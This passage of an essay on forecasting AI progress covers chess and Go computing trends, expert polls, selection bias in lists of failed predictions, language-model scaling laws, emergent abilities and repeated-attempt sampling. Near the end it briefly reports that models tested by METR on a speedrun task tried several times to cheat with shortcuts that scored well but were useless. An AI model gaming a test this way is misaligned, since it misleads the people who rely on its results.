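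Hardware has a somewhat larger role in Thompson and colleagues' figures. Across 104 results since 1990, Go programs with ten times the computing power had ratings 246 points higher on average. At that rate, the fortyfold increase from the smallest machine to the largest cluster should have added about 390 points. AlphaGo gained 278 between the third and last rows of the table, which cover the same increase in ordinary processors. The 7,500-fold gap to Deep Blue would be worth about 950 points, about 490 from better chips and 460 from using more of them. Better chips were available to everyone, so only the 460 points, or about two ranks, reflect a willingness to pay for a bigger machine.

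These are loose estimates. The two papers calculated their ratings differently, so their points may not be equivalent. As in chess, the 246 includes software improvements made while computers were getting faster. Computing power accounts for only 49% of the variation in Go ratings, compared with 88% in chess, as one would expect in a game where the method changed twice and extra speed was nearly useless for part of the time.

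Besides the hardware it played on, DeepMind's program needed 50 graphics processors for about a month to train its networks, not counting the self-play games that supplied the data. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while individuals or pairs had written most of the earlier programs. Testing the finished program can't show how much of its strength came from a new idea and how much came from paying a large team to find that idea and make it work. But others used the idea too. By early 2016, a very small team at Facebook had reached 5 dan with a neural network program, and an experimental version of Zen with neural networks had briefly reached 7 dan.

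Progress after the Lee match is also evidence against explaining AlphaGo's success by the size of its cluster. According to Okun, the version that beat Ke Jie ran on one machine and used a tenth of the computation that the Lee version did. A version from October 2017 beat the Ke Jie version in 89 games out of 100, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). Some of the computation had moved from playing to training. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computation used to train the largest AI projects was growing about tenfold a year, mainly because researchers were using and paying for more chips.

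Much of the disagreement over whether AlphaGo broke the trend comes from comparing it with different trends. It arrived about a year early by the 2012 trend in handicap stones, which is hardly a break, but it was a jump of four to nine years relative to the slower progress of programs in 2014 and 2015. The new method seems to have supplied most of the strength, and DeepMind's money brought the date forward. In the summer of 2016 Zen beat a 6-dan professional with a two-stone handicap, so the best commercial program was perhaps two or three stones weaker than the top players. If it had improved by one stone a year, it would have caught up in 2018 or 2019.

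### What AlphaGo did not refute

AlphaGo never used brute force in the narrow sense, so it did not refute the claim that this method fails at Go. At 100,000 positions per second and 200 moves per turn, a full-width search with perfect alpha-beta pruning would need about 80 seconds to look six plies ahead. AlphaGo followed its chosen lines as far as 50 moves. Hsu's opposite claim, that full-width search would succeed with enough speed and a good way of storing results, also remains untested, because nobody built his machine.

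AlphaGo refuted the inference that computers would fail at Go because brute force would not work. That inference also depended on the premise that programmers would find no other way to use a computer's power, but Good had already suggested one in 1965, a program that learns.

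## What expert polls and lists of failed predictions can show

The forecasts discussed so far came from individuals, and people remember many of them because they were wrong. A poll should be fairer, since it records every answer before anyone knows which is right. Computer scientists held several informal polls about chess and a well-known one about Go, and researchers later collected old AI predictions to check their accuracy. Both kinds of evidence need careful interpretation, though one chess poll came within three years of the right date.

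### Simon and Newell's ten years

Later forecasters were often reacting to one famous mistake. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, that another would write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

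Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, checked the list five months after Deep Blue's victory. The chess prediction had taken 39 years to come true instead of ten. His closest match for the theorem came in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved an algebra problem that had puzzled mathematicians for more than 60 years. But a mathematician had posed the problem, so the program proved the theorem without discovering it. Sullivan had no candidate for the music prediction and found the one about psychology hard to assess.

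Simon and Newell based their dates on their impression of how fast recent research was moving. Chess programs had almost no track record in 1958 from which to measure a trend.

Schaeffer (2001) called the AI literature "replete with optimistic predictions" about chess. But Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, and found that people often exaggerate the early hype. For example, *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky of MIT expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This forecast is much quoted, but Minsky denied having made it, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Some people were also sceptical from the start. When McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs at a 1961 panel discussion that computers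 would soon do much more, Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what the field as a whole believed. Of the 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed, only 27% wrongly expected human-level AI within 20 years. Another 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

By then researchers were becoming wary of optimism. According to Muehlhauser, a search for forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive found only three published between 1971 and 1992. In 1984 senior researchers warned their colleagues that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter". The warning made sense for AI in general but was a poor guide to chess, where programs had been gaining about 45 rating points a year. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts that same year could not agree whether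 a computer would ever beat the top human player, which one did 13 years later.

### Polls about chess

At a computer chess championship in 1982, people gave very different predictions of when a computer would become world champion. Monroe Newborn said five years, and the tournament director, Michael Valvo, said ten. The Spracklens, who had written the home-computer program Sargon, said 15, which was right. Ken Thompson said more than 20, and some said never. The most popular guess was around 2000.

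The best-documented poll took place at the 1989 world championship for chess programs in Edmonton, Canada. Organisers asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. In the 1993 online discussion that included Phelps, Whitley passed on the results from Levy and Newborn's book. Feng-hsiung Hsu said 1994, the chess player and programmer Larry Kaufman 1995, Robert Hyatt 2000 and David Levy 2014. David Cahlander answered "never". The median was about 2000 and the mean was 2005.

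The mean was later than the median because a few people could name very late years, but nobody could name one before 1989. The mean also left out Cahlander, because his answer, "never," is not a number. Leaving out such answers makes any group look more optimistic than it is. If he was the only one to answer "never," counting it as 2100 would move the mean to 2007, and counting it as 3000 would move it to 2028. The median avoids this problem because "never" can be ranked after the latest date, and it hardly matters how far after.

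The median was only three years late. That was partly luck, because 2000 was a round number and had already been the favourite seven years earlier. The correct answer also depended on a close match, since Kasparov would have tied with Deep Blue in 1997 if he had scored another half point. Programs drew three matches against Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik, another world champion, in 2002 and 2003, and did not beat a reigning champion again until Kramnik lost in 2006. A slightly different result in 1997 could therefore have delayed the correct date by several years.

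The question was also ambiguous, as people noticed when Whitley repeated it in 1993, because "defeat" could mean winning a game or a match. Don Wedding answered 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Roy Eassa said 1993 and 2003. Paul Rubin thought 1996 was a reasonable guess for a game but said "never" for a match, because no champion would agree to play a machine that was obviously getting stronger. Hyatt, who had taken part in the poll, explained that the participants had meant a match.

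Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996 and the match 15 months later. Wedding had predicted the game for 1996, which was right, and the match for 2020, which was 23 years too late. He could have calculated that a 24-year gap was too long. A program rated 200 points below the champion scores about 25% on average, which is enough to win an occasional game. If its rating rises by 45 points a year, it catches up with the champion in less than five years.

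Eight people in the 1993 discussion gave or bet on a date for a match or for champion-level play, or ruled a match out. Their median answer fell between 2003 and 2008. They were a small group of volunteers, but their typical answer was later than the one from Edmonton, even though only four years remained.

### The show of hands about Go

In June 2012, about 1,050 people gathered in San Francisco to celebrate the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. They included 32 of the 39 living winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, according to Communications of the ACM's *In Honor of Alan Turing*. A question came up during one panel about when computers would beat the best human Go players.

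Thompson, himself a Turing Award winner, answered first. He recalled a computer chess championship around 1980 where everyone had to predict when a program would beat the world champion, and everyone but him was far too optimistic. He was very pessimistic about Go too. The moderator asked for a show of hands on how long Go would take, starting at 90 years and going down by tens. A reasonable number of people chose ten years. When he asked who thought it would take less than ten, one man raised his hand, and people laughed. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui three years and four months later, and Lee Sedol five months after that.

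Thompson's story probably influenced the vote. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just heard, which psychologists call anchoring. The audience heard a famous computer chess pioneer warn against optimism, and then heard the figure of 90 years. His warning was also one-sided. Many chess forecasters had been too early, but Thompson's own forecast, as mclure reported it in 1981, was for between 2006 and 2011, which was nine to 14 years too late. That was no better than the five-year forecast by Newborn, an optimist he could have been warning against, which was ten years too early.

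The wording was also unclear, since "ten years" could mean within ten years or about ten years. Someone who expected a computer victory in eight years might have raised a hand at ten and lowered it at "less than ten", thinking the moderator now meant something much sooner. The single hand therefore probably understates how many people expected an early victory. Many others never raised a hand, perhaps because they had no opinion or thought a computer win would take more than 90 years.

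The question format may have pushed the answers even later. AI Impacts reports modest evidence that people forecast later dates when asked how likely an event is by a given year than when asked to name the year themselves.

Finally, winning a Turing Award doesn't make someone an expert in computer Go. The audience came from every branch of computer science, and probably few of them knew that Zen had beaten Takemiya with a four-stone handicap three months earlier. The show of hands is good evidence that eminent computer scientists were not following Go programs closely, but it is little evidence of what Go programmers such as Hiroshi Yamashita expected.

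### Forecasts for many games at once

Specialists did better when they forecast a level of play for each game. In 1990 L. V. Allis, H. J. van den Herik and I. S. Herschberg predicted how strong programs would be in 2000, and in 2000 van den Herik and two other colleagues did the same for 2010. Both sets of forecasts, which Tsan-sheng Hsu reproduces, use five levels, from highest to lowest: solved, over champion (clearly better than the best human), world champion (equal to the best human), grand master (better than most human players) and amateur.

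These are the forecasts for 2000 that have a reasonably clear result:

| Game | Forecast for 2000 | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Men's Morris | solved | solved in 1995 | right |
| Go-Moku | solved | solved in 1995 | right |
| Awari | solved | solved in 2002 | two years late |
| Checkers | over champion | program took the title in 1994 | right |
| Othello | over champion | program beat the champion 6–0 in 1997 | right |
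| Renju | over champion | solved in 2000 | right |
| Chess | world champion | Deep Blue won in 1997 | right |
| Go, full board | amateur | about 6 kyu in 1997 | right |

Awari is an African game played with seeds, and renju is a stricter version of Go-Moku. The original list also included Connect Four and Qubic as solved, but they don't count as forecasts because programmers had solved both before 1990.

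The second set covers some of the same games:

| Game | Forecast for 2010 | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awari | solved | solved in 2002 | right |
| Checkers | solved | solved in 2007 | right |
| Othello | solved | solved in 2023 | 13 years late |
| Chess | over champion | program beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006 | right |
| Go, 9 × 9 board | world champion | program won an even game against a top professional in 2009 | probably right |
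| Chinese chess | world champion | professional 7-dan level from 2007, unfinished in 2015 | wrong |
| Shogi | grand master | program beat a woman professional in 2010 | right |
| Go, full board | amateur | 1 dan in 2010 | right |

*Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (Müller, 2023) gives the date for Othello. Proving that perfect play leads to a draw required searching about 10^18 positions on supercomputers.

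Thirteen of these 16 forecasts were right or probably right, and in all three misses the programs took longer than expected. The specialists were therefore not generally pessimistic about computers, though the 2012 show of hands might suggest they were. They had the advantage of knowing how well programs already played each game and of looking only ten years ahead.

The broad levels also made the forecasts easier to get right. "Amateur" in Go covers everyone from a beginner to a 7-dan player. The forecast was right for 2000 and again for 2010, although programs had improved by about six ranks in between. Someone who recorded only the level would have seen no progress for 20 years and then a jump from the lowest level to the second highest in 2016.

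Specialists can also lack information that a company keeps to itself. In a survey dated 22 October 2015, Hsu noted that Go had seen no major breakthrough since 2012. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui earlier that month, but DeepMind had not yet announced the result.

### Why lists of mistakes lean one way

Many people form their view of AI forecasting from lists of predictions that went wrong. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 predictions, one per person, made between 1950 and 2025. Alan Turing looked furthest ahead, predicting in 1950 how well computers would imitate human conversation in 2000. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the shortest-range forecast, saying in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Of the 23 forecasters, 22 expected the event too early.

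The list can't show that forecasters are usually too optimistic, because the rule for choosing entries guarantees that result. A forecast is included if its deadline passed before the event happened. The one exception is Hubert Dreyfus, whom the compilers included as a counterexample. They credit him with claiming that computers could not play competent chess, but in 1965 he made a weaker claim about the programs of the time and gave no date.

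Suppose nine people in 1960 predict the year of some event. The first says 1970, the next 1980, and so on up to 2050. The event happens in 2010, exactly in the middle, so as a group they are neither optimistic nor pessimistic. In 2005, a list of missed deadlines contains four predictions, all too early, and after 2010 it still contains the same four. The predictions of 2020 to 2050 were just as wrong, but they never join the list because the event happened before their deadlines.

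A list of refuted "nevers" has the opposite fault. A "never" is proved wrong only when the event happens, so everyone on such a list was too pessimistic. Kasparov would have several entries. According to Scientific American (1990), a reporter asked him in January 1988 whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered, "No way." Ten months later the grandmaster Bent Larsen lost to the computer Deep Thought. In a 1989 interview translated in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*, Kasparov called the idea of a computer world champion "Ridiculous!"

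Around the same time, Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery told Compute! (1990) that a computer would be champion within four years, a forecast that belongs on the list of missed deadlines. The Spracklens' 15-year forecast, made in 1982, came true in 1997, so it belongs on neither list.

Lists of failed predictions show that well-informed people can be badly wrong, and they provide cases whose reasoning we can examine. But they can't show how often forecasters are wrong, because they leave out the successes. Twenty-three misses would be a poor record out of 30 dated forecasts but a good one out of 300.

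### What the databases can show

A better approach is to collect every prediction, whether or not it has failed. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. They converted each of the 95 into a single year and compared the years.

Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed were spread over time in much the same way as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. They found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell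 within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They gave a good explanation of why experts might do badly. People develop sound judgement on tasks where they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had received such feedback. Chess programmers got feedback every year at their tournaments, which may be one reason the Edmonton median was so close.

The statistical evidence is weaker. With so few predictions, the gap between 34% and 39% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so a considerable difference between experts and non-experts could have gone undetected. Even if the two groups predicted similar dates, that would not show they were equally accurate, since most of the dates were still in the future.

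The comparison with failed predictions has a deeper flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out. Short forecasts fail sooner than long ones. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person each predicts AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, without AI, six of the nine predictions have failed:

| Length of forecast | Made | Failed by the end of 2010 |
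|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 | 3 |
| 20 years | 3 | 2 |
| 30 years | 3 | 1 |

If people's forecasting habits never changed, failed forecasts would have shorter time horizons on average than the rest. So if the failed predictions in a real database look just like all the others, people's habits probably did change. Armstrong and Sotala took this resemblance as a sign that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes, but on its own it suggests the opposite. Directly comparing predictions from before and after 2000 is more favourable to their view, because the two groups do look much alike.

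The results also depend on which predictions the database includes. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version without duplicates, survey averages and entries that were not really about general AI, which leaves 65 predictions instead of 95. The six from before 1980 all expected AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole set. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is about 1.6%. The pioneers who published dates seem to have been unusually optimistic, though six people are a small sample.

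Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s made 18, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012 produced 23. People who talk to each other share assumptions, so 18 forecasts from one circle provide much less evidence than 18 independent ones. The original collectors worked for an institute with ties to the same circle, and they might have found quite different forecasts if they had searched among machine learning researchers. Muehlhauser also notes that most early AI publications gave no timetable. Sceptics may have had less reason to write about when AI would arrive.

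AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes how collections of AI predictions can come to favor early dates. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect human-level AI by then will mention it, and the others will probably write about something else. Someone collecting predictions from these books would find only the early dates. Even explicit disagreement can go unrecorded. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of human-like conversation, by 2029. The original database included Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no".

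Surveys suffer less from this problem, because people answer whether or not they have anything exciting to say. Their median dates are later than those in public statements by comparable people, by very roughly a decade or a little less. But surveys can't correct for who enters a field, and AI Impacts (2015) argues that people tend to join fields they expect to make progress. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers.

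### What a fair sample would need

To measure whether forecasters lean towards optimism or pessimism, researchers must choose the people and the questions before the outcomes are known. Each person should answer privately, before hearing anyone else's view. Researchers should specify whether winning one game is enough or a match is required. They should also record answers such as "not before 2050" and "never", and include the forecasts that came true in the final count.

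Until an event happens, only the forecasts that gave early dates can have failed, so a fair comparison has to wait or treat the later ones as undecided. A single event is also not enough to judge by. The 43 people in Edmonton gave 43 answers, but all were graded against the same match. If Kasparov had won it, most of the errors would have changed together. The forecasts for many games are more useful, though the games were not fully independent, since faster computers helped in most of them.

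The Edmonton poll still comes closest to a fair sample among the old polls. The organisers put one question to a defined group eight years before the event it asked about, and the book includes even Cahlander's answer of "never". But the reported results give only one predicted year per person, with no probabilities.

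## Language models: steady improvement in training, sudden success on tasks

Chess programmers could measure progress by ratings, and Go programmers by handicap stones. Developers of language models have a steadier measure, the model's error in predicting text. They can often calculate in advance how much this error will shrink with ten times as much computation, but they have been much worse at predicting what the finished model will be able to do.

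### What a scaling law predicts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. At each point, the model gives every possible token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model always gave the correct token a 25% probability, its loss would be 1.39, and raising that probability to 50% would lower the loss to 0.69.

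In 2020 a team led by the physicist Jared Kaplan showed that this loss falls smoothly, over many powers of ten, as models get larger and train on more data. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such measurements. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler letters is

loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers find the other five values by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable.

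Training takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to N times D. If a and b are both 0.3, which is close to published estimates, the best way to use more computation is to increase N and D by the same factor. With 100 times the computation, a model can have ten times the parameters and train on ten times the data, which shrinks both fractions by a factor of 10^0.3, or about two. Halving the part of the loss above E therefore takes about 100 times as much computation, and halving it again takes another factor of 100.

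Researchers have made mistakes with these laws too. Kaplan's team concluded that developers should use most of their extra computation for larger models and relatively little for more data. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so developers had trained the largest models of the time on far too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details of the small experiments behind the two laws.

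Lourie and colleagues tested how many combinations of training settings researchers must try at each model size to get a reliable law. These settings, chosen before each training run, include how strongly the model adjusts its parameters after each error. The team fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with 268 million. With only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they could not get a usable law. With 64 they could see one, but it became accurate only with 256.

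Even an accurate law for the loss does not predict particular abilities, because the loss is an average over all tokens and one ability may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln(90)/10,000, or 0.00045. Someone watching only the average would miss the model's change from hopeless to fairly good at arithmetic.

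Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues rely on this finding, which other researchers reported in 2025. But it doesn't show which abilities models will have at a loss that none has reached yet. Lourie and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that performance improves reliably with scale on as few as 39% of tasks.

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on this second stage, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The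 Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

### Claims that scaling had reached a limit

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an example on Lex Fridman's podcast of something he thought a language model could never learn: if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He argued that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this because "that information is just not present in any text." Fourteen months later, GPT-4 could answer questions of this kind.

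LeCun was probably right that few texts state outright that an object on a table moves with the table. But many sentences about tables, trays and moving vehicles make sense only if this is true, so a model can learn it by learning to predict those sentences. The example doesn't refute his broader point that text is a poor source for many physical skills. A model that can answer a question about pushing a table may still be unable to control a robot that pushes one.

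Two months later the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay in *Nautilus* called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He thought the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 a year later, and by October 2026 AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If Marcus meant that progress was about to stall, he was wrong. But he didn't specify a date or how to measure returns, and in one sense they had always been diminishing, since each halving of the reducible loss takes another hundredfold increase in computation.

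Other parts of the essay have held up better. Marcus objected that scaling laws do not describe comprehension, and the small share of tasks that improve reliably with scale gives him some support. He also recommended combining neural networks with conventional symbolic software. OpenAI and Anthropic did something like this when they used Lean to check their refutations.

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were giving AI companies disappointing results. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left earlier that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The 2010s had been the age of scaling, he said, and "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". Marcus went further in the headline of his newsletter, "CONFIRMED: LLMs have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns". (LLMs are large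 language models.)

Sutskever's claim was only about pretraining, and it fits OpenAI, his former company, well. Two years after his claim, OpenAI published its pretraining losses. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years after GPT-4. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

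Marcus's headline was about language models as a whole, and they kept improving. The best score on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, rose from about 145 in March 2025 to 159 in March 2026. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, notes that the index began climbing about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The reports of a plateau therefore appeared at about the time progress on the index sped up.

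That speed-up may not be real. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a point on such an index has no natural size, because it depends on the assumptions used to combine the tests, and that a shared flaw in measurement might explain the 2024 acceleration. This is a good reason to doubt that progress doubled in speed, but little reason to think it stopped, since the newer models solved many problems that the older ones could not.

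Forecasters who heard in 2024 that pretraining had stalled were in much the same position as Go programmers in 2014, when Monte Carlo programs were improving slowly and neural networks were a few months away. The report was accurate about the current method but a bad guide to progress in the field. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again in 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the published losses as evidence that even pretraining alone had not plateaued.

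### Why success can look sudden

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of what they called emergent abilities in language models. They defined an ability as emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025), Wei's team plotted accuracy against size for several families of models and found step-like curves in arithmetic, translation and reasoning. Someone who had tested only the small models would have seen scores near zero, or near what guessing would produce, with no trend to extend.

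A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. (This Schaeffer is not the Jonathan Schaeffer who led the Chinook project.) Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right with probability p, the chance of a completely correct answer is p^20.

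| Chance of getting one step right | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | almost 0% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

When p, a model's chance of getting each step right, rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 12% to 82%. On a 100-step task, p can rise from 0.80 to 0.95 and the model will still fail almost every time.

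Schaeffer's team checked this idea on arithmetic problems. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly right answers instead of requiring an exact match, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. They then made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly enough.

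Steady gains in Elo rating look sudden in the same way to anyone who watches only a chess program's results against the champion.

But for many purposes, the harsh score is what matters. One wrong line can stop a computer program from running, and one false step invalidates a proof. The software developer Willison (2026) described the models of November 2025 as getting "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which much harder coding problems became possible. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, the OpenAI researcher also attributed the feeling of sudden progress to reliability crossing a threshold. The change in what people can do with a model is real even if the model itself improved smoothly.

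A steadily improving measure helps a forecaster predict success on a task only if the forecaster already knows how the two are related. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time and its per-step error rate halves every year. Its success rate on a 20-step task will reach 50% when the error rate falls to 3.4%, which will take about a year and a half. A forecaster who knows all this can predict when the jump will come while the model is still failing seven times out of eight. But if the task takes 100 steps, the error rate has to fall to 0.7%, which will take almost four years.

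The number of steps in most tasks is unknown. A model may also correct some of its errors, in which case p^20 underestimates its chance of success. Schaeffer's team chose their smoother scores after Wei's team had published the jumps. They showed that many of the jumps had a gradual cause, but not that anyone could have predicted when they would occur.

### Forecasting when an ability appears

Some jumps remain even with a smooth score. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers saved many copies during training. The study used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the two largest sizes, every run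 learned it. At smaller sizes, some runs never did, and the successful ones learned it at widely different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

The team tracked the probability that each model assigned to the right answer, a continuous measure with no pass mark. This probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. The models' attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens affect the next prediction, changed at the same time. In one example, one head began to focus on the previous token and another on the part of the sequence to copy. When the researchers transplanted these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the new ability.

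This is good evidence that something inside the models changed abruptly, but it covers only simple tasks, most of them tested on a single example, in models far smaller than the leading ones. If the largest models behave the same way, even a perfect formula for the average run would leave some uncertainty about the one run a company pays for.

Hong and Hong saw a similar change in a model with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. Its output changed rather suddenly from fragments to real words, with no visible kink in the loss curve. One tiny model is not enough to tell how common such changes are.

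An internal change that comes before an ability could warn that the ability is coming. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this with forecasts registered in advance, so nobody could adjust the rules after seeing the results. The ability was induction, in which a model notices that a sequence has occurred before and predicts the same continuation. The expected warning was an attention head that focuses on the previous token.

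Howe trained 30 small models on an artificial language, changing only the random starting values. They acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The warning sign appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss was equally good at ranking the runs by when they acquired induction, but it gave only 50 steps' notice, too little for a useful forecast. Howe then applied the warning-sign rule, unchanged, to ten new runs in each of two new set-ups. The rule's 300-step prediction window contained the actual time of acquisition in all ten runs of the first set-up and nine of the second.

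The rule also failed under some conditions. Howe designed another language in which focusing on the previous token was useful for a different reason, and trained ten models that could not acquire induction. The warning sign appeared in all ten, so every alarm was false. Requiring a second sign as well removed the false alarms. The 975-step gap also varied, and halving the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, more than doubled it. But the sign appeared at a roughly constant proportion of the way to the ability, about 84%, and a rule based on this proportion passed a further test on five runs.

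These forecasts depend on knowing which ability to expect and which internal change comes before it. Researchers had studied both in detail for induction. They have no comparable warning sign for an ability like finding flaws in software.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 finished models from 2022 to 2026. For each benchmark, they drew a boundary at the score that only about 2% of models exceed for a given amount of pretraining computation. At 10^24 calculations, for example, the boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems.

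They then fitted the boundary to one period and checked it on models from the next three months. It held up well on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of newer models below it was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, newer models kept scoring above it. Models also improved a lot in mathematics after pretraining, so better post-training methods could raise the boundary more.

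These checks covered only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and only amounts of computation that earlier models had already used. The boundary is therefore a useful guide to the scores of upcoming models of familiar size. The checks don't show whether it can also predict the scores of a model ten times larger than any before it, or of one trained by a new method.

### Many attempts at one problem

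Users can also use more computation after training by letting a model try a problem many times and keeping an answer that passes a check. This is the closest equivalent to search in chess and Go. The model proposes answers much as AlphaGo's policy network proposed moves, and the check determines whether an answer succeeds, as the rules of the game determine who has won.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1%:

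| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

If a model fails at a problem 99 times out of 100, someone who pays for 300 attempts will still almost always get at least one correct solution, without any further training. The same model would look almost useless on a test that allows only one attempt.

The formula needs a separate value of p for each problem, and using an average over many problems can mislead. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time on half the problems in a test and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 1%. With p = 1%, the formula gives a 95% chance of solving a problem in 300 attempts, but 300 attempts at each problem will solve only about 50% of them, and more attempts will barely help.

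Checking is the harder condition. Among 300 answers to a problem with p = 1%, about three are right, and without a check the user has no good way to find them. Taking the most common answer fails if some wrong answer turns up more often than the right one. Even a slightly faulty check is unreliable at this success rate. If it passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones, then out of 10,000 attempts it passes about 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones. An answer that passes is only about 50% likely to be right, however many attempts the user makes.

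The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR, a research group that tests AI models, had models try to improve a "speedrun", a project whose contributors compete to finish a fixed job faster. Careful verification showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The models also tried several times to cheat with shortcuts that scored well on the test but would have been useless in practice.

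Repeated attempts help most when answers are easy to check, as with factoring, where anyone can multiply the proposed factors, or proofs that a program like Lean can check. They help much less with a business plan or a historical judgment. Extra computation should therefore bring success earlier in some fields than in others, even for the same model.

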